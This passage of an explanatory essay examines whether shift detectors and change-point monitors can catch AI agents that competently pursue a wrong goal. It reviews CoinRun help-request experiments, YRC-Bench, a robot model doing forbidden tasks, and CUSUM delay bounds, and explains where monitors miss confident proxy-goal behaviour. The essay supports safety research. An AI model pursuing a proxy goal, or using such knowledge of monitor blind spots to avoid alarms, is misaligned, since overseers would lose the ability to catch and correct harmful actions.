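Detection can still be learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite. For the standard networks that Fang and colleagues consider, some network size then makes it learnable whenever the supports don't overlap. Digital pictures are finite in number, but this helps little, because a picture of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 levels for each of three colours can take about 10^29,592 forms. In the simplest version of the problem, the detector family must also be able to represent almost every way of dividing the inputs into normal and abnormal.

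A more useful positive result is that detection is learnable when abnormal inputs keep a minimum distance from all normal ones, given a bounded input space and a suitable family of detectors. In this *far* case, even a simple method that compares each input with its nearest training examples works. Fang and colleagues left the *near* case open. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility results to the area under the curve, so leaving the threshold unset doesn't avoid them.

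The main reply, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025), is in part more pessimistic. It shows that even with no restrictions on the detector family, no learning method can guarantee an expected error below q(1 − q) in every case where the supports of normal and abnormal inputs don't overlap. Here q is the share of deployment inputs that are abnormal. If q is 10 percent, the bound is 9 percent, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would be wrong 10 percent of the time.

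In their counterexample, the normal inputs are all the points between 0 and 1 except one, and that one is the abnormal input. No finite sample reveals which point is missing. The counterexample also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would be enough if the family contained an error-free detector.

In the rest of the reply, Garov and Chaudhuri get more encouraging results by relaxing the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed may depend on the distribution, with no common limit. The far case is then learnable even in an unbounded input space, by a detector that accepts any input within the known minimum distance of a training example. Some near cases are learnable too, provided the supports don't overlap and the density of either the normal or the abnormal inputs varies smoothly, within known limits. They suggest that detectors may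 work reasonably well in practice because real data and the usual benchmarks have properties like these.

Goal misgeneralization probably doesn't share those properties. Moving a coin changes only a few pixels, and a clean plate may differ from a dirty one by a smear of sauce. Measured in pixels, these are near cases, where the guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to check. A detector that compared the positions of objects might make the moved coin a far case, but its designer would have to choose to compare positions.

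### Two robots, one alarm

Even a perfect detector, without any of these problems, couldn't distinguish a robot with the wrong goal from one with the right goal. The argument for this is again original reasoning based on published results.

Robot A has the intended goal, and robot B has the proxy goal of clearing the table. They act identically on every input in S. If they work in identical kitchens with the same guests and the same chance events, they receive the same first input. As long as they act alike, their next inputs are also the same. Their input streams therefore match up to and including the first input on which they act differently, and a monitor that receives only inputs must raise the same alarms at the same moments for both robots up to that point.

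When the porcelain appears, the alarm goes off in both kitchens, even though robot B was about to load the cups and robot A was about to leave them on the table. The robots' inputs may differ after that, but only because robot B has already acted.

*Norms at a Price* notes that policies that behave alike on every input that can appear in training receive identical updates, so training could not have separated the robots either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example of an agent trained on labels that are always correct. The agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they later give different labels to code written to deceive.

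This kind of ambiguity is common in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found it in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. The same training procedure could produce many models that did equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behaved very differently in deployment.

Recording the robots' acts as well as their inputs would not help a monitor before the porcelain appeared. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes the general point that if two hypotheses about a system predict the same observable data under a given test regime, no rule based on that data can decide between them, and the system may still behave quite differently outside that regime.

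To tell the robots apart earlier, someone would need another kind of evidence, such as the network's internals or its training. Brown and Young try to predict their maze agents' choices from the training procedure, and test their predictions in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. But robots A and B could come from the same procedure and differ only in their random seed, like the agents that split between the yellow gem and the line. Past behaviour is limited evidence even under favourable assumptions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a model of the world guides the agent, and derive theoretical bounds on how well past behaviour can predict its actions in a new environment.

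In an invented example, 200 different shifts each set off one alarm, and only 10 of the shifts separate the two goals. Robot B fails on those 10, so 5 percent of its alarms concern a goal failure, while none of robot A's do. If the company thinks it is equally likely to have built either robot, it should expect 2.5 percent of alarms to concern a goal failure. Some of the other 190 alarms may still be useful, because a shift can also cause a capability failure.

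The 5 percent is a maximum only if all 200 shifts set off the alarm. A monitor that flagged the same 10 and skipped 100 of the others would reach 10 percent. But the company would need to know which shifts separate the goals to build such a monitor on purpose, and the support argument was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

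## Do shift detectors notice when a trained agent's goal comes apart from the intended one?

Few experiments have directly tested whether shift detectors notice when an agent pursues the wrong goal. In those that have, standard detectors mostly missed the wrong goal or reacted too late. None of these detectors is close to the perfect support detector that the support argument assumes. Some compute their score from the policy's own outputs. Others measure how far the current input is from the training data, and how well they work depends on which features they use to measure that distance.

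### Scores that measure hesitation

The cheapest scores reuse what the policy has already computed. If an agent has K possible actions, its network ends in K numbers z₁, …, z_K, called *logits*. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities, from which the agent draws its next action:

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

Suppose the dinner robot can pick up the nearest object, move on or wait. The table gives five common scores for two invented sets of logits, one where the robot clearly favors one action and one where it is undecided.

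| Score | Formula | Decided (6, 1, 0) | Undecided (2, 1.8, 1.6) | Suspicious when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | largest p_i | 0.99 | 0.40 | Low |
| Margin | largest p_i minus second largest | 0.98 | 0.07 | Low |
| Maximum logit | largest z_i | 6 | 2 | Low |
| Entropy | −Σ p_i log p_i | 0.06 | 1.09 | High |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(z_i) | −6.01 | −2.91 | High |

Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when all actions are equally likely. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy and the maximum logit but not the probabilities. For example, subtracting 4 from each of the decided robot's logits would leave its behaviour unchanged but raise its energy to −2.01, higher than the undecided robot's.

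All five scores measure how unsure an agent is about which action to take, and a wrong goal doesn't by itself make an agent unsure. When the porcelain is on the table, the robot's training favors the same action as on every other evening, picking up whatever is there. Its logits may well be close to 6, 1 and 0, in which case no alarm goes off. These scores detect capability failures more easily. A robot that can't find the edge of a plate in dim light may not strongly favor any action, although networks can also be confidently wrong when their skills fail.

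Hesitation can also be harmless. For example, a robot's policy may have high entropy because the robot can pass a chair equally well on either side. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) found that the variance of a policy's planned movements was a poor sign of failure in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, because successful runs could also have high variance.

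Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier's outputs measure uncertainty about which of its known labels fits an image, not about whether any of them fits. A photograph of several objects can split a classifier's output between labels that are all correct, even though the photograph comes from its training distribution. Output-based scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

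For goal misgeneralization, missing a shift matters more than raising a false alarm. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks at thresholds that raised false alarms on 5 percent of familiar images, and the output-based scores missed more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images on average. The scores did even worse with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was right 96 percent of the time on familiar data, but at the same false-alarm rate the scores missed over 90 percent of examples from two other collections of text.

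### Scores that measure distance

Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data, rather than how uncertain the policy is about which action to take. Engineers first choose the features used to measure this distance, such as sensor readings or the activations of the policy network's last hidden layer, from which the network computes the logits.

The *Mahalanobis distance* takes account of how much each feature normally varies. Let x be the list of features for the current input, μ their average in training and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The squared distance is

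D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose two features vary independently in training, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input 10 units from the average scores 1 if the difference is in the first feature and 100 if it is in the second. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) applies this formula to agents, with a small correction to Σ that keeps the calculation stable. It tests this detector and seven others in a moon-landing game, on faults such as corrupted or delayed sensor readings and altered dynamics rather than on changes that separate two goals.

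One average may fit badly if the training data fall into several clusters, so for classifiers, engineers often compute a separate average for each label and use the distance to the nearest one. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) adapts this to agents by fitting one distribution of features for each action the policy takes. It tests the method on Atari games with random, adversarial and out-of-distribution changes to the agent's observations.

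*Deep SVDD* (deep support vector data description), which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced, trains a separate network to produce the features. This network φ, with weights W, learns to place all n training inputs close to a fixed centre c. Training minimises

(1/n) Σ_i ‖φ(x_i; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ_l ‖W_l‖²,

where the second term keeps the weights in each layer l small. After training, the anomaly score of an input x is its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x; W) − c‖². *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains how to find the centre. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and then reconstructs them, first learns from the normal data, and c is the average of the compressed inputs.

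This training needs no abnormal examples, so nobody has to guess what will go wrong. But it also doesn't reward the network for reacting to any particular novelty. In CoinRun, the network has to map levels with varied backgrounds and monsters to nearly the same point. It is then a matter of chance whether a level with the coin in the open ends up far from that point.

### Features the model never needed

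The choice of features matters even more when they come from the model being monitored. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training had never required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the features it computed for the two animals overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance on those features detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

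The dinner robot may have the same problem. It never had to distinguish clean plates from dirty ones, because every plate in the test kitchen was dirty. If its network computes the same features for both, any score based on those features will be the same too, and changing the formula or threshold won't help.

To estimate how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from familiar and unfamiliar images, labeled as such. Even with these labels, which a real detector wouldn't have, the classifier couldn't fully separate the two groups. The shortfall was still more than 5 percent for the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale image data. A more flexible classifier might find a separation that a linear one misses, so they go slightly too far in treating this as error that no feature-based method can remove. But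 separating the groups without labels would be much harder than doing so with either kind of classifier.

The useful features may also be present but outnumbered by unhelpful ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a particular set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set made detection worse on others. Someone would have to know in advance what kind of novelty to expect, which the support argument was meant to make unnecessary.

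Several popular remedies don't solve this. One is to train an *ensemble* of models and flag inputs on which they disagree. But with enough training data, the models agree about the known labels, and Li and colleagues argue that their disagreement then becomes less informative about novelty. Another is to add unfamiliar examples to the training data with their own label. In one test, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the unfamiliar examples were cups and skyscrapers. The resulting network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble doing the same for hamsters and mice.

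*Outlier exposure* trains a model to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images. It improved detection on most of Li and colleagues' benchmarks that introduced new kinds of object, but lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. A household robot trained this way might be more likely to raise an alarm when it encounters the hearing aid, but perform worse by candlelight.

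All of these experiments used classifiers, which learn from labelled examples. An agent, which learns from reward, might in principle represent more of its surroundings because it has to navigate them.

### The coin agent asks for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test on an agent with a known wrong goal, reported in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They used the version of CoinRun in which Langosco and colleagues had demonstrated goal misgeneralization, with the coin at the far right in training and at a random place in the test. They also trained a second agent on the test levels to stand in for a human supervisor who knows what to do there.

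At every step, a detector scored the situation. If the score crossed the threshold, the expert chose the action for that step, and then the first agent resumed control. Trinh and colleagues ran each method on 1,000 random seeds and compared average reward at equal rates of expert help, because an agent that gets help more often collects more coins.

Five of the methods used the policy's outputs: the maximum probability, the maximum logit, the entropy, the probability of the sampled action, and the logit of that action. Thresholds came from the training levels. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its maximum probability fell below the 20th percentile of training steps.

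In the test levels, a threshold chosen this way led to requests on almost the same share of steps as in training, 20 percent in this example. That helps control the number of requests, but it is also a bad sign. If moving the coin had made the agent less decided overall, there should have been more requests than in training. The expert's interventions also changed the agent's path through the levels, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that these scores had about the same distribution before and after the shift.

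With all five methods, the agent still collected more coins than it did without help, even when it rarely asked, and the methods did not differ significantly. In individual runs, Trinh and colleagues found that the agent asked most often at the far right wall and rarely when it reached the coin in the middle of the level. It had usually run past the coin by the time it asked for help.

One interpretation from Trinh and colleagues is that the agent realises at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler possible explanation is that every successful training run ended at the wall, so the policy had no practice at standing there while the level continued. The detectors responded to that new situation, but they had missed the earlier change that mattered, which didn't alter what the agent was inclined to do.

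Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, hoping that it would react as soon as the misplaced coin came into view. They tested one version on the raw image and another on the activations of the policy's second-to-last layer. The raw-image version did only slightly better than the output-based scores, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. The activation version did clearly better, and it triggered requests for help throughout the level instead of mainly at the end.

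However, neither version beat an agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step. Random asking did significantly better than the output-based scores and about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues also found no correlation between when the coin appeared and when the feature-based Deep SVDD asked for help. Deep SVDD probably did better than the output-based scores because it spread its requests over the level, as random asking does.

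### Was the coin in the agent's features at all?

To find out how much better a detector could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two help policies directly on the test levels. Each policy chose at every step whether the original agent or the expert should act. Nobody could use such a policy in practice, because it has to be trained in the situations that are supposed to be new. Both policies earned far more reward than the other methods, and more than the expert playing alone.

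The policy that received raw images asked for help on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received the original agent's features asked on 6.1 percent of steps when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent. This second policy tended to ask near ledges. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so asking there was a good way to collect them without detecting them.

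Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin, which fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that a coin in the picture made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. But the evidence is indirect. A help policy may not use the coin even if the agent's features represent it, because ledges are easier to learn from. A more direct test would train a simple classifier to find the coin in the agent's features.

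If they are right, the coin agent resembles Li and colleagues' animal classifier. Going right was enough to earn the reward in training, so the network didn't have to represent the coin. The correlation between going right and reaching the coin gave the agent the wrong goal, and it also removed the information a feature-based detector would need to detect that goal. This makes goal misgeneralization especially hard to detect from the agent's own features, though not for every wrong goal. The agent with too many keys presumably had to represent both keys and chests, since it collected keys and opened chests.

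Another limitation, which affects the experiment's most surprising result, is that average reward depends on both how well a detector recognises the shift and how much the expert helps once called. For example, if a level has five steps near the coin and the agent gets the coin whenever the expert controls at least one of them, an agent that asks for help at random on 20 percent of steps will get the coin in 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, of levels. Yet random requests are useless for detecting the shift, with an AUROC of 0.5. An agent whose detector never raises a false alarm but goes off only at the wall would get no coins in this example.

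The success of random asking therefore shows that early help from an expert is valuable in CoinRun, and that the other methods added too little information to make up for asking late. It doesn't show that random alarms detect wrong goals. The ledge strategy is another example of high reward without detection. A monitor meant to stop an agent before it does damage is better judged by how often its alarm goes off when a misplaced coin is in view and how often it goes off when none is. Trinh and colleagues give these figures only for the two help policies trained on the test levels.

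### Nineteen environments, mostly harder ones

One game is a narrow basis for a conclusion, but several of the same researchers followed up with a much larger comparison in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026). Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), covers 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks. They compared 23 methods and trained and evaluated more than 2,600 help policies.

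When an agent asks for help in this benchmark, it loses α × R̄ of reward for each step the expert controls, where R̄ is the average reward per step that the expert earns alone. The value of α ranges from 0, where there is no penalty, to 1, where an agent that always asks for help ends up with about zero reward. The overall score is the area under the curve of reward against α.

No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Random asking again did well, beating more sophisticated methods in several of them. Output-based scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments, mostly video games and robot tasks. Trinh and colleagues found the opposite order with the misplaced coin.

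The reversal makes sense given what changed between training and test. In the video games, the agents trained on easy levels and were tested on hard ones, including in CoinRun, where the benchmark varies the difficulty instead of moving the coin away from the wall. The test mazes had larger grids or wider lava gaps, and the robot arm had to handle unfamiliar shapes and colours. Most of these shifts test whether an agent's skills still work, and hesitation is a reasonable sign that they don't. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple scores may be enough when a shift mainly affects the agent's behaviour rather than the look of its surroundings.

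The way they set the thresholds also favours detecting capability failures. They assumed no access to the expert or the test environments during training, so they simulated the test in the training environment, with an undertrained version of the agent as the struggling novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. They then chose the threshold that worked best for this pair. This is a sensible way to learn when an unskilled agent needs help, but a skilled agent with the wrong goal needs help at different moments. In CoinRun, for example, an undertrained agent might need help at the monsters, while a skilled one with the wrong goal needs it only at the coin.

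The comparison may also be unfair to Deep SVDD. Danesh and colleagues ran it with a software library's default settings, without further tuning. Their appendix says the agent hands over control when its anomaly score is *below* the threshold, although a high score should indicate an unusual input. The main text states the rule correctly, so the error may be only in the appendix's description, but if the code followed the appendix, the Deep SVDD results would mean very little.

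One of the mazes, DistShift, comes from a family in which a wrong goal is at least possible. The agent always starts with the target in the same corner and the lava in the same place. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study of a policy in the form of a readable decision tree, whose rules showed that the agent had not learned the general goal of reaching the target. When the researchers moved the target and the lava, the agent got stuck. They call this goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck looks more like a capability failure. Results from an environment labeled "goal misgeneralization" therefore don't necessarily concern competent pursuit of a proxy goal.

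Another result from YRC-Bench does apply to wrong goals. Danesh and colleagues also trained help policies directly on the test environments, as Trinh and colleagues had done. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies that received the raw observations did better than those that received only the agent's features or outputs. The advantage was smaller in the mazes, where the agent's input is already a compact list of symbols. An agent trained only to do its task often seems not to learn what someone else would need to know to predict when it will fail.

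### Robots that confidently do the wrong task

Research on robot arms has moved towards detectors that combine several signals, partly because erratic and confident failures look so different. Agia's dissertation, building on *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), treats them as separate problems. Its policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the beginning and then plan again, so that successive plans overlap in time. A score called STAC adds up the differences between overlapping plans:

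η_t = D(plan 0, plan 1) + D(plan 1, plan 2) + … up to time t.

D measures how much the two distributions of possible movements differ over the steps that both plans cover. A robot whose plans keep changing soon accumulates a high score. In a task where two robots closed a box of unfamiliar size, one version of STAC detected 99 percent of the failures and wrongly flagged about 7 percent of the successes.

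When the robots failed consistently, STAC's recall dropped to 44 percent. Agia gives the example of a policy that confidently puts an object in the wrong place. Adding a vision-language model that received a task description and a video of the robot raised recall to 93 percent. The consistent failures also included robots that stalled or drifted off, so the 44 percent isn't an estimate for wrong goals alone. But it shows that a detector can miss more than half of failures when the robot fails consistently.

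Distance-based detectors had the opposite problem in the box-closing task. Three of them used a neural network to process camera images, then compared the results with those from successful runs. With unfamiliar boxes, they flagged every run, including the successful ones.

An obvious compromise is to require both signs. FIPER, a system from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions have high entropy. It predicted 91 percent of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a version that needed only one of the two signs. This rule seems well suited to ordinary robot failures, but it could miss a wrong goal, because a confident agent would not meet the entropy condition however strange its surroundings were. The version that needs only one sign could still raise an alarm when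 the observations are unfamiliar.

*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) tests detectors on robots that competently do something forbidden. The experiment uses OpenVLA, a model with about seven billion parameters that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The model had learned ten tasks in one simulated scene, such as putting a bowl on a stove. Because the scene is the same for every task, only the instruction determines the goal.

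The robot was then told *not* to do one of the tasks. In 120 runs, it did the forbidden task 95 times (79 percent) and stalled in the other 25. That is almost the same as its 78 percent success rate when told to do a task. The behaviour fits a simple proxy goal of doing whatever task the instruction mentions. None of the ten training instructions contained a negation, so pursuing this goal during training would have looked the same as obeying.

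Srivastava and Aqlan describe this as a form of goal misgeneralization. A linear classifier could perfectly distinguish instructions with "not" from instructions with neutral extra words of the same length, using activations from the network's fourth layer. By layer 28 its accuracy had fallen to 76 percent, with 50 percent being chance. The early layers encoded the word, but it had no detectable effect on which task the robot carried out. This complicates the alternative explanation that the model simply can't process "not", which would make the error a failure of language skill. It also means that the early layers contained the information a detector would need, unlike the coin agent's features as Trinh and colleagues interpret them.

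Standard failure detectors still caught few of these failures. An entropy-based detector flagged 21 percent of the runs in which the robot did the forbidden task and 19 percent of those in which it stalled. A classifier trained to predict success from the network's activations flagged 7 percent of the forbidden-task runs. The change in the input was obvious, since a filter for the words "not", "don't" and "never" would have flagged all of those runs. But someone would have had to know to look for those words, and a general detector of unfamiliar words would presumably also have flagged harmless ones such as "please".

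In a second test, Srivastava and Aqlan changed the instruction while the robot was already moving. Of 285 such runs, only 35 percent followed the new instruction. Most of the others stalled, but in 23 the robot completed a wrong task. They could use 17 of these to test how well each monitor distinguished wrong-task runs from runs in which the robot complied. Entropy reached an AUROC of 0.67 and the success classifier 0.75. A monitor that estimated which task the robot was pursuing and compared it with the instruction reached 0.96. Seventeen runs from one model in one scene are too few for a precise ranking, but the gap between 0.67 and 0.96 is large. The best monitor also had access to the instruction, which a shift monitor lacks.

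*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports similar behaviour in another robot model. Altered instructions often triggered other movements the robot had learned from demonstrations, even though these didn't satisfy the request. In one test, the robot chose the wrong object but tracked it correctly when it was not in its usual place. Its visual control still worked, so a detector that looked for clumsy or erratic movement would have had little evidence of the error.

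*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) reports the most encouraging result, from a monitor that tracks objects instead of pixels or the agent's features. The programs it monitors play the Atari games Seaquest and Kangaroo or adjust the capacity of a computer service. Over windows of 500 steps, it records how often each kind of object moves, appears or vanishes, and how quantities such as counters change. It raises an alarm when one of these statistics leaves the range it had in normal runs, or when the program has too few successes. It missed 3 percent of 295 failures in Seaquest, 12 percent of 34 in Kangaroo and none of 46 in the computer service. Without the count of successes, it missed 6, 24 and 0 percent, respectively.

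These failures were of all kinds, so the figures don't show how well the monitor would detect a wrong goal. It might notice the surplus of keys in Langosco and colleagues' game, because more keys would vanish as the agent collected them. The misplaced coin would be harder to detect, since a count of how often a coin appears doesn't include its position. The high recall also comes with false alarms. The monitor responds to change whether or not the program fails, so an agent with the right goal would set it off too.

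## How quickly can a change be detected at a given false-alarm rate?

Even a good detector flags some familiar inputs, and few owners would put up with a robot that stopped at every flag. A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting until several flags have accumulated, but this delays true alarms. Statisticians study this trade-off as *change-point detection*. Their central result is a limit on how short any method can make the average delay at a given false-alarm rate.

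Change-point detection is "the determination that a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations". Gary Lorden, who proved an early version of this limit on detection speed in 1971, co-wrote that definition for general readers, and Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) quote it in *Beyond boundaries*.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a detector checks the dinner robot's camera image at every step and flags it if it looks unusual. It flags 5 percent of images in familiar kitchens and 50 percent in one new customer's kitchen. A single flag proves little, because flags also occur in familiar kitchens, but it is evidence of a change because it is ten times as likely after the change as before. A step without a flag is weaker evidence against a change, because it is almost twice as likely before the change as after.

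The *log-likelihood ratio* puts both on the same scale. If p₀(x) is the probability of an observation x before the change and p₁(x) its probability afterwards, then

ℓ(x) = log [p₁(x) / p₀(x)].

With natural logarithms, the evidence from a flag is log(0.50/0.05) = 2.30, and the evidence from a step without a flag is log(0.50/0.95) = −0.64. If the observations are independent, their total evidence is the sum of these values.

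A plain running total would work badly, though. During a long quiet period it would sink far below zero, and after a change it would need a long time to climb back. The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) procedure, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ(x_n)), starting from W₀ = 0.

The alarm goes off when W_n reaches a threshold b. If the first five steps are flag, no flag, flag, flag and no flag, W_n is 2.30, 1.66, 3.96, 6.27 and 5.62. With b = 5, the alarm would go off at the fourth step.

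In a familiar kitchen, the average step changes the total by 0.05 × 2.30 − 0.95 × 0.64, or about −0.49. After the change, the average step adds 0.83. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019) explains that the downward drift and the floor at zero keep the total low until something changes, and then the upward drift carries it past any threshold.

CUSUM improved on a simpler method from factory quality control, the *Shewhart chart* of the 1920s, which raises an alarm as soon as one measurement falls outside fixed limits. The chart doesn't use earlier measurements, so it can be very slow to detect small changes. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), the inventors of both methods wanted schemes that were easy to use and worked well, and the proofs of optimality came later.

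*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) plots a noisy measurement whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500, a change too small to see on the graph. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 steps later, while a threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at step 112.

### Counting false alarms and delay

The usual measure of false alarms is the *average run length to false alarm*, the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. One false alarm per million steps means an average run length of a million. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) notes in its review of the field that CUSUM with threshold b has an average run length of at least e^b. A threshold of log(1,000,000), about 13.8, therefore guarantees an average run length of at least a million.

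When a monitor's alarm threshold is high, the time until its first false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution. If that time averages one million steps, the chance of a false alarm is about 10 percent in the first 100,000 steps and 63 percent in the first million.

Delay is harder to summarise, because it depends on when the change happens and what came before. If a few chance flags have already raised the total, the alarm comes sooner. Let ν be the step at which the change happens and T the step at which the alarm goes off. The two standard measures are

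- **Lorden's delay:** sup_ν ess sup E_ν[(T − ν)⁺ | x₁, …, x_{ν−1}]
- **Pollak's delay:** sup_ν E_ν[T − ν | T ≥ ν]

Here E_ν is the average over runs in which the change happens at step ν, and "sup" means the largest value over all possible times of change. Lorden's measure also uses the history before the change that gives the longest delay, written "ess sup", and counts an early alarm as zero delay. Moshe Pollak's 1985 measure averages over the histories with no alarm before the change, so it can never exceed Lorden's.

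CUSUM's worst-case detection delay equals its delay for a change at the first step. Detection is slowest when the data before the change leave the running total at zero, which is also its value when monitoring begins.

### The shortest possible delay

How fast a monitor can be depends on how different the observations become. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures this as the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation made after the change:

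D(p₁‖p₀) = Σ p₁(x) log [p₁(x) / p₀(x)].

It is the amount of evidence that a typical observation after the change provides. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and infinite if the change brings observations that could never have occurred before. In the new customer's kitchen it is 0.83, the average upward step we calculated earlier.

If the average run length to false alarm is γ, no method can have an average delay much shorter than

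log γ / D(p₁‖p₀).

Lorden proved this for his own measure of delay, and Tze Leung Lai later proved it for Pollak's. The result holds in the limit as false alarms become rarer, so it is an approximation at any particular false-alarm rate.

Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove a more general version, and their proof shows where the logarithm comes from. They divide time into blocks of f steps. If false alarms are γ steps apart on average, then in at least one block the chance of a false alarm, given none so far, is at most f/γ. If the change happens at the start of that block, it multiplies the probability of any particular sequence of observations in the block by e^L, where L is the sum of the sequence's log-likelihood ratios. After the change, L is typically about f × D, so the chance of an alarm in the block stays tiny until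 f × D gets close to log γ. A monitor that usually detected the change faster than this would raise false alarms less than γ steps apart on average.

CUSUM attains the limit because its total must rise from zero to b = log γ, and each observation after the change adds D on average. Veeravalli and Banerjee make this precise with *Wald's identity*, by which the average total at stopping equals the average step times the average number of steps. Apart from a small overshoot past b, the average number of steps is log γ / D. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, even when false alarms are common.

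The table applies the formula to two changes in the detector's flag rate.

| Flag rate before and after | Value of a flag | Value of a step without one | KL divergence | Delay at one false alarm per million steps | Delay at one per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 0.69 | −0.05 | 0.021 | About 670 steps | About 330 steps |
| 5% to 50% | 2.30 | −0.64 | 0.83 | About 17 steps | About 8 steps |

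Accepting a thousand times as many false alarms only halves the detection delay, while raising the post-change flag rate from 10 to 50 percent shortens it by a factor of forty. So an engineer who wants faster alarms will usually gain more from a detector that is better at telling apart conditions before and after the change than from a looser threshold.

These delays are approximate. With a threshold of 13.8, Flynn and Yoo's upper limit on the delay is about 780 steps for the rise to 10 percent and about 20 for the rise to 50 percent. An engineer could also get somewhat shorter delays than the table's by using simulations to find a lower threshold with the same false-alarm rate, since e^b is only a minimum for the average run length. Detecting the rise to 10 percent would still take hundreds of steps.

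The limit applies to whatever data the monitor receives. If hand-painted porcelain could not have appeared in the test kitchen, the KL divergence between the raw images is infinite and the theory allows an immediate alarm, as with the perfect support detector. But a detector that also flags new tablecloths and odd reflections reduces those images to a stream of flags, and the flag rate may rise only from 5 to 10 percent. No rule for combining the flags can recover the information the detector discarded.

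### Delay against time to harm

An alarm is useful only if it sounds before the harm occurs. Suppose the robot processes one image per second, and the hot water starts twenty minutes after the robot loads the first cup. A delay of 670 steps is about eleven minutes, so either change in the table would usually set off the alarm in time. If the robot instead takes thirty seconds to carry a cup to the sink and drop it in, only the rise to 50 percent would usually set off the alarm in time.

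If the detector instead produces at most one flag per evening, 670 steps take almost two years. A limit of one false alarm per million evenings is also far too strict, since it means one in about 2,700 years. But even at one per thousand evenings, the rise to 10 percent takes about eleven months to detect.

An average delay also doesn't show how late some alarms come. Each flag adds log(10), or about 2.30, so a total that starts at zero needs at least six flags to reach the alarm threshold of log(1,000,000). If half of all images set off a flag after the change, the chance that the first six all do is one in 64. If the total starts at zero and the harm comes at the fifth step, this monitor can't prevent it.

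When the first step does the damage, the monitor has only one observation of the change, and the Shewhart chart is the best method. For a given average run length, it has the highest possible chance of raising the alarm at the step where the change happens, as Xie and colleagues explain. If a higher score always means a change is more likely, the same threshold is best for a change of any size, so the designer doesn't have to guess the size.

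Even the best chance of catching a change on the first image can be poor. If a detector flags 5 percent of familiar images, raising an alarm at every flag would cause a false alarm about every twenty steps. Avoiding this requires a graded score and a much higher threshold. If the scores of familiar images follow a bell curve, the threshold must be 4.75 standard deviations above the average to get one false alarm per million steps. Even a large change that raises the average score by three standard deviations would then trigger an alarm on the first image only 4 percent of the time. CUSUM would detect the same change in about three steps on average, but the harm would already have happened. At one false alarm per thousand steps, the chance of an alarm on the first image rises to 46 percent.

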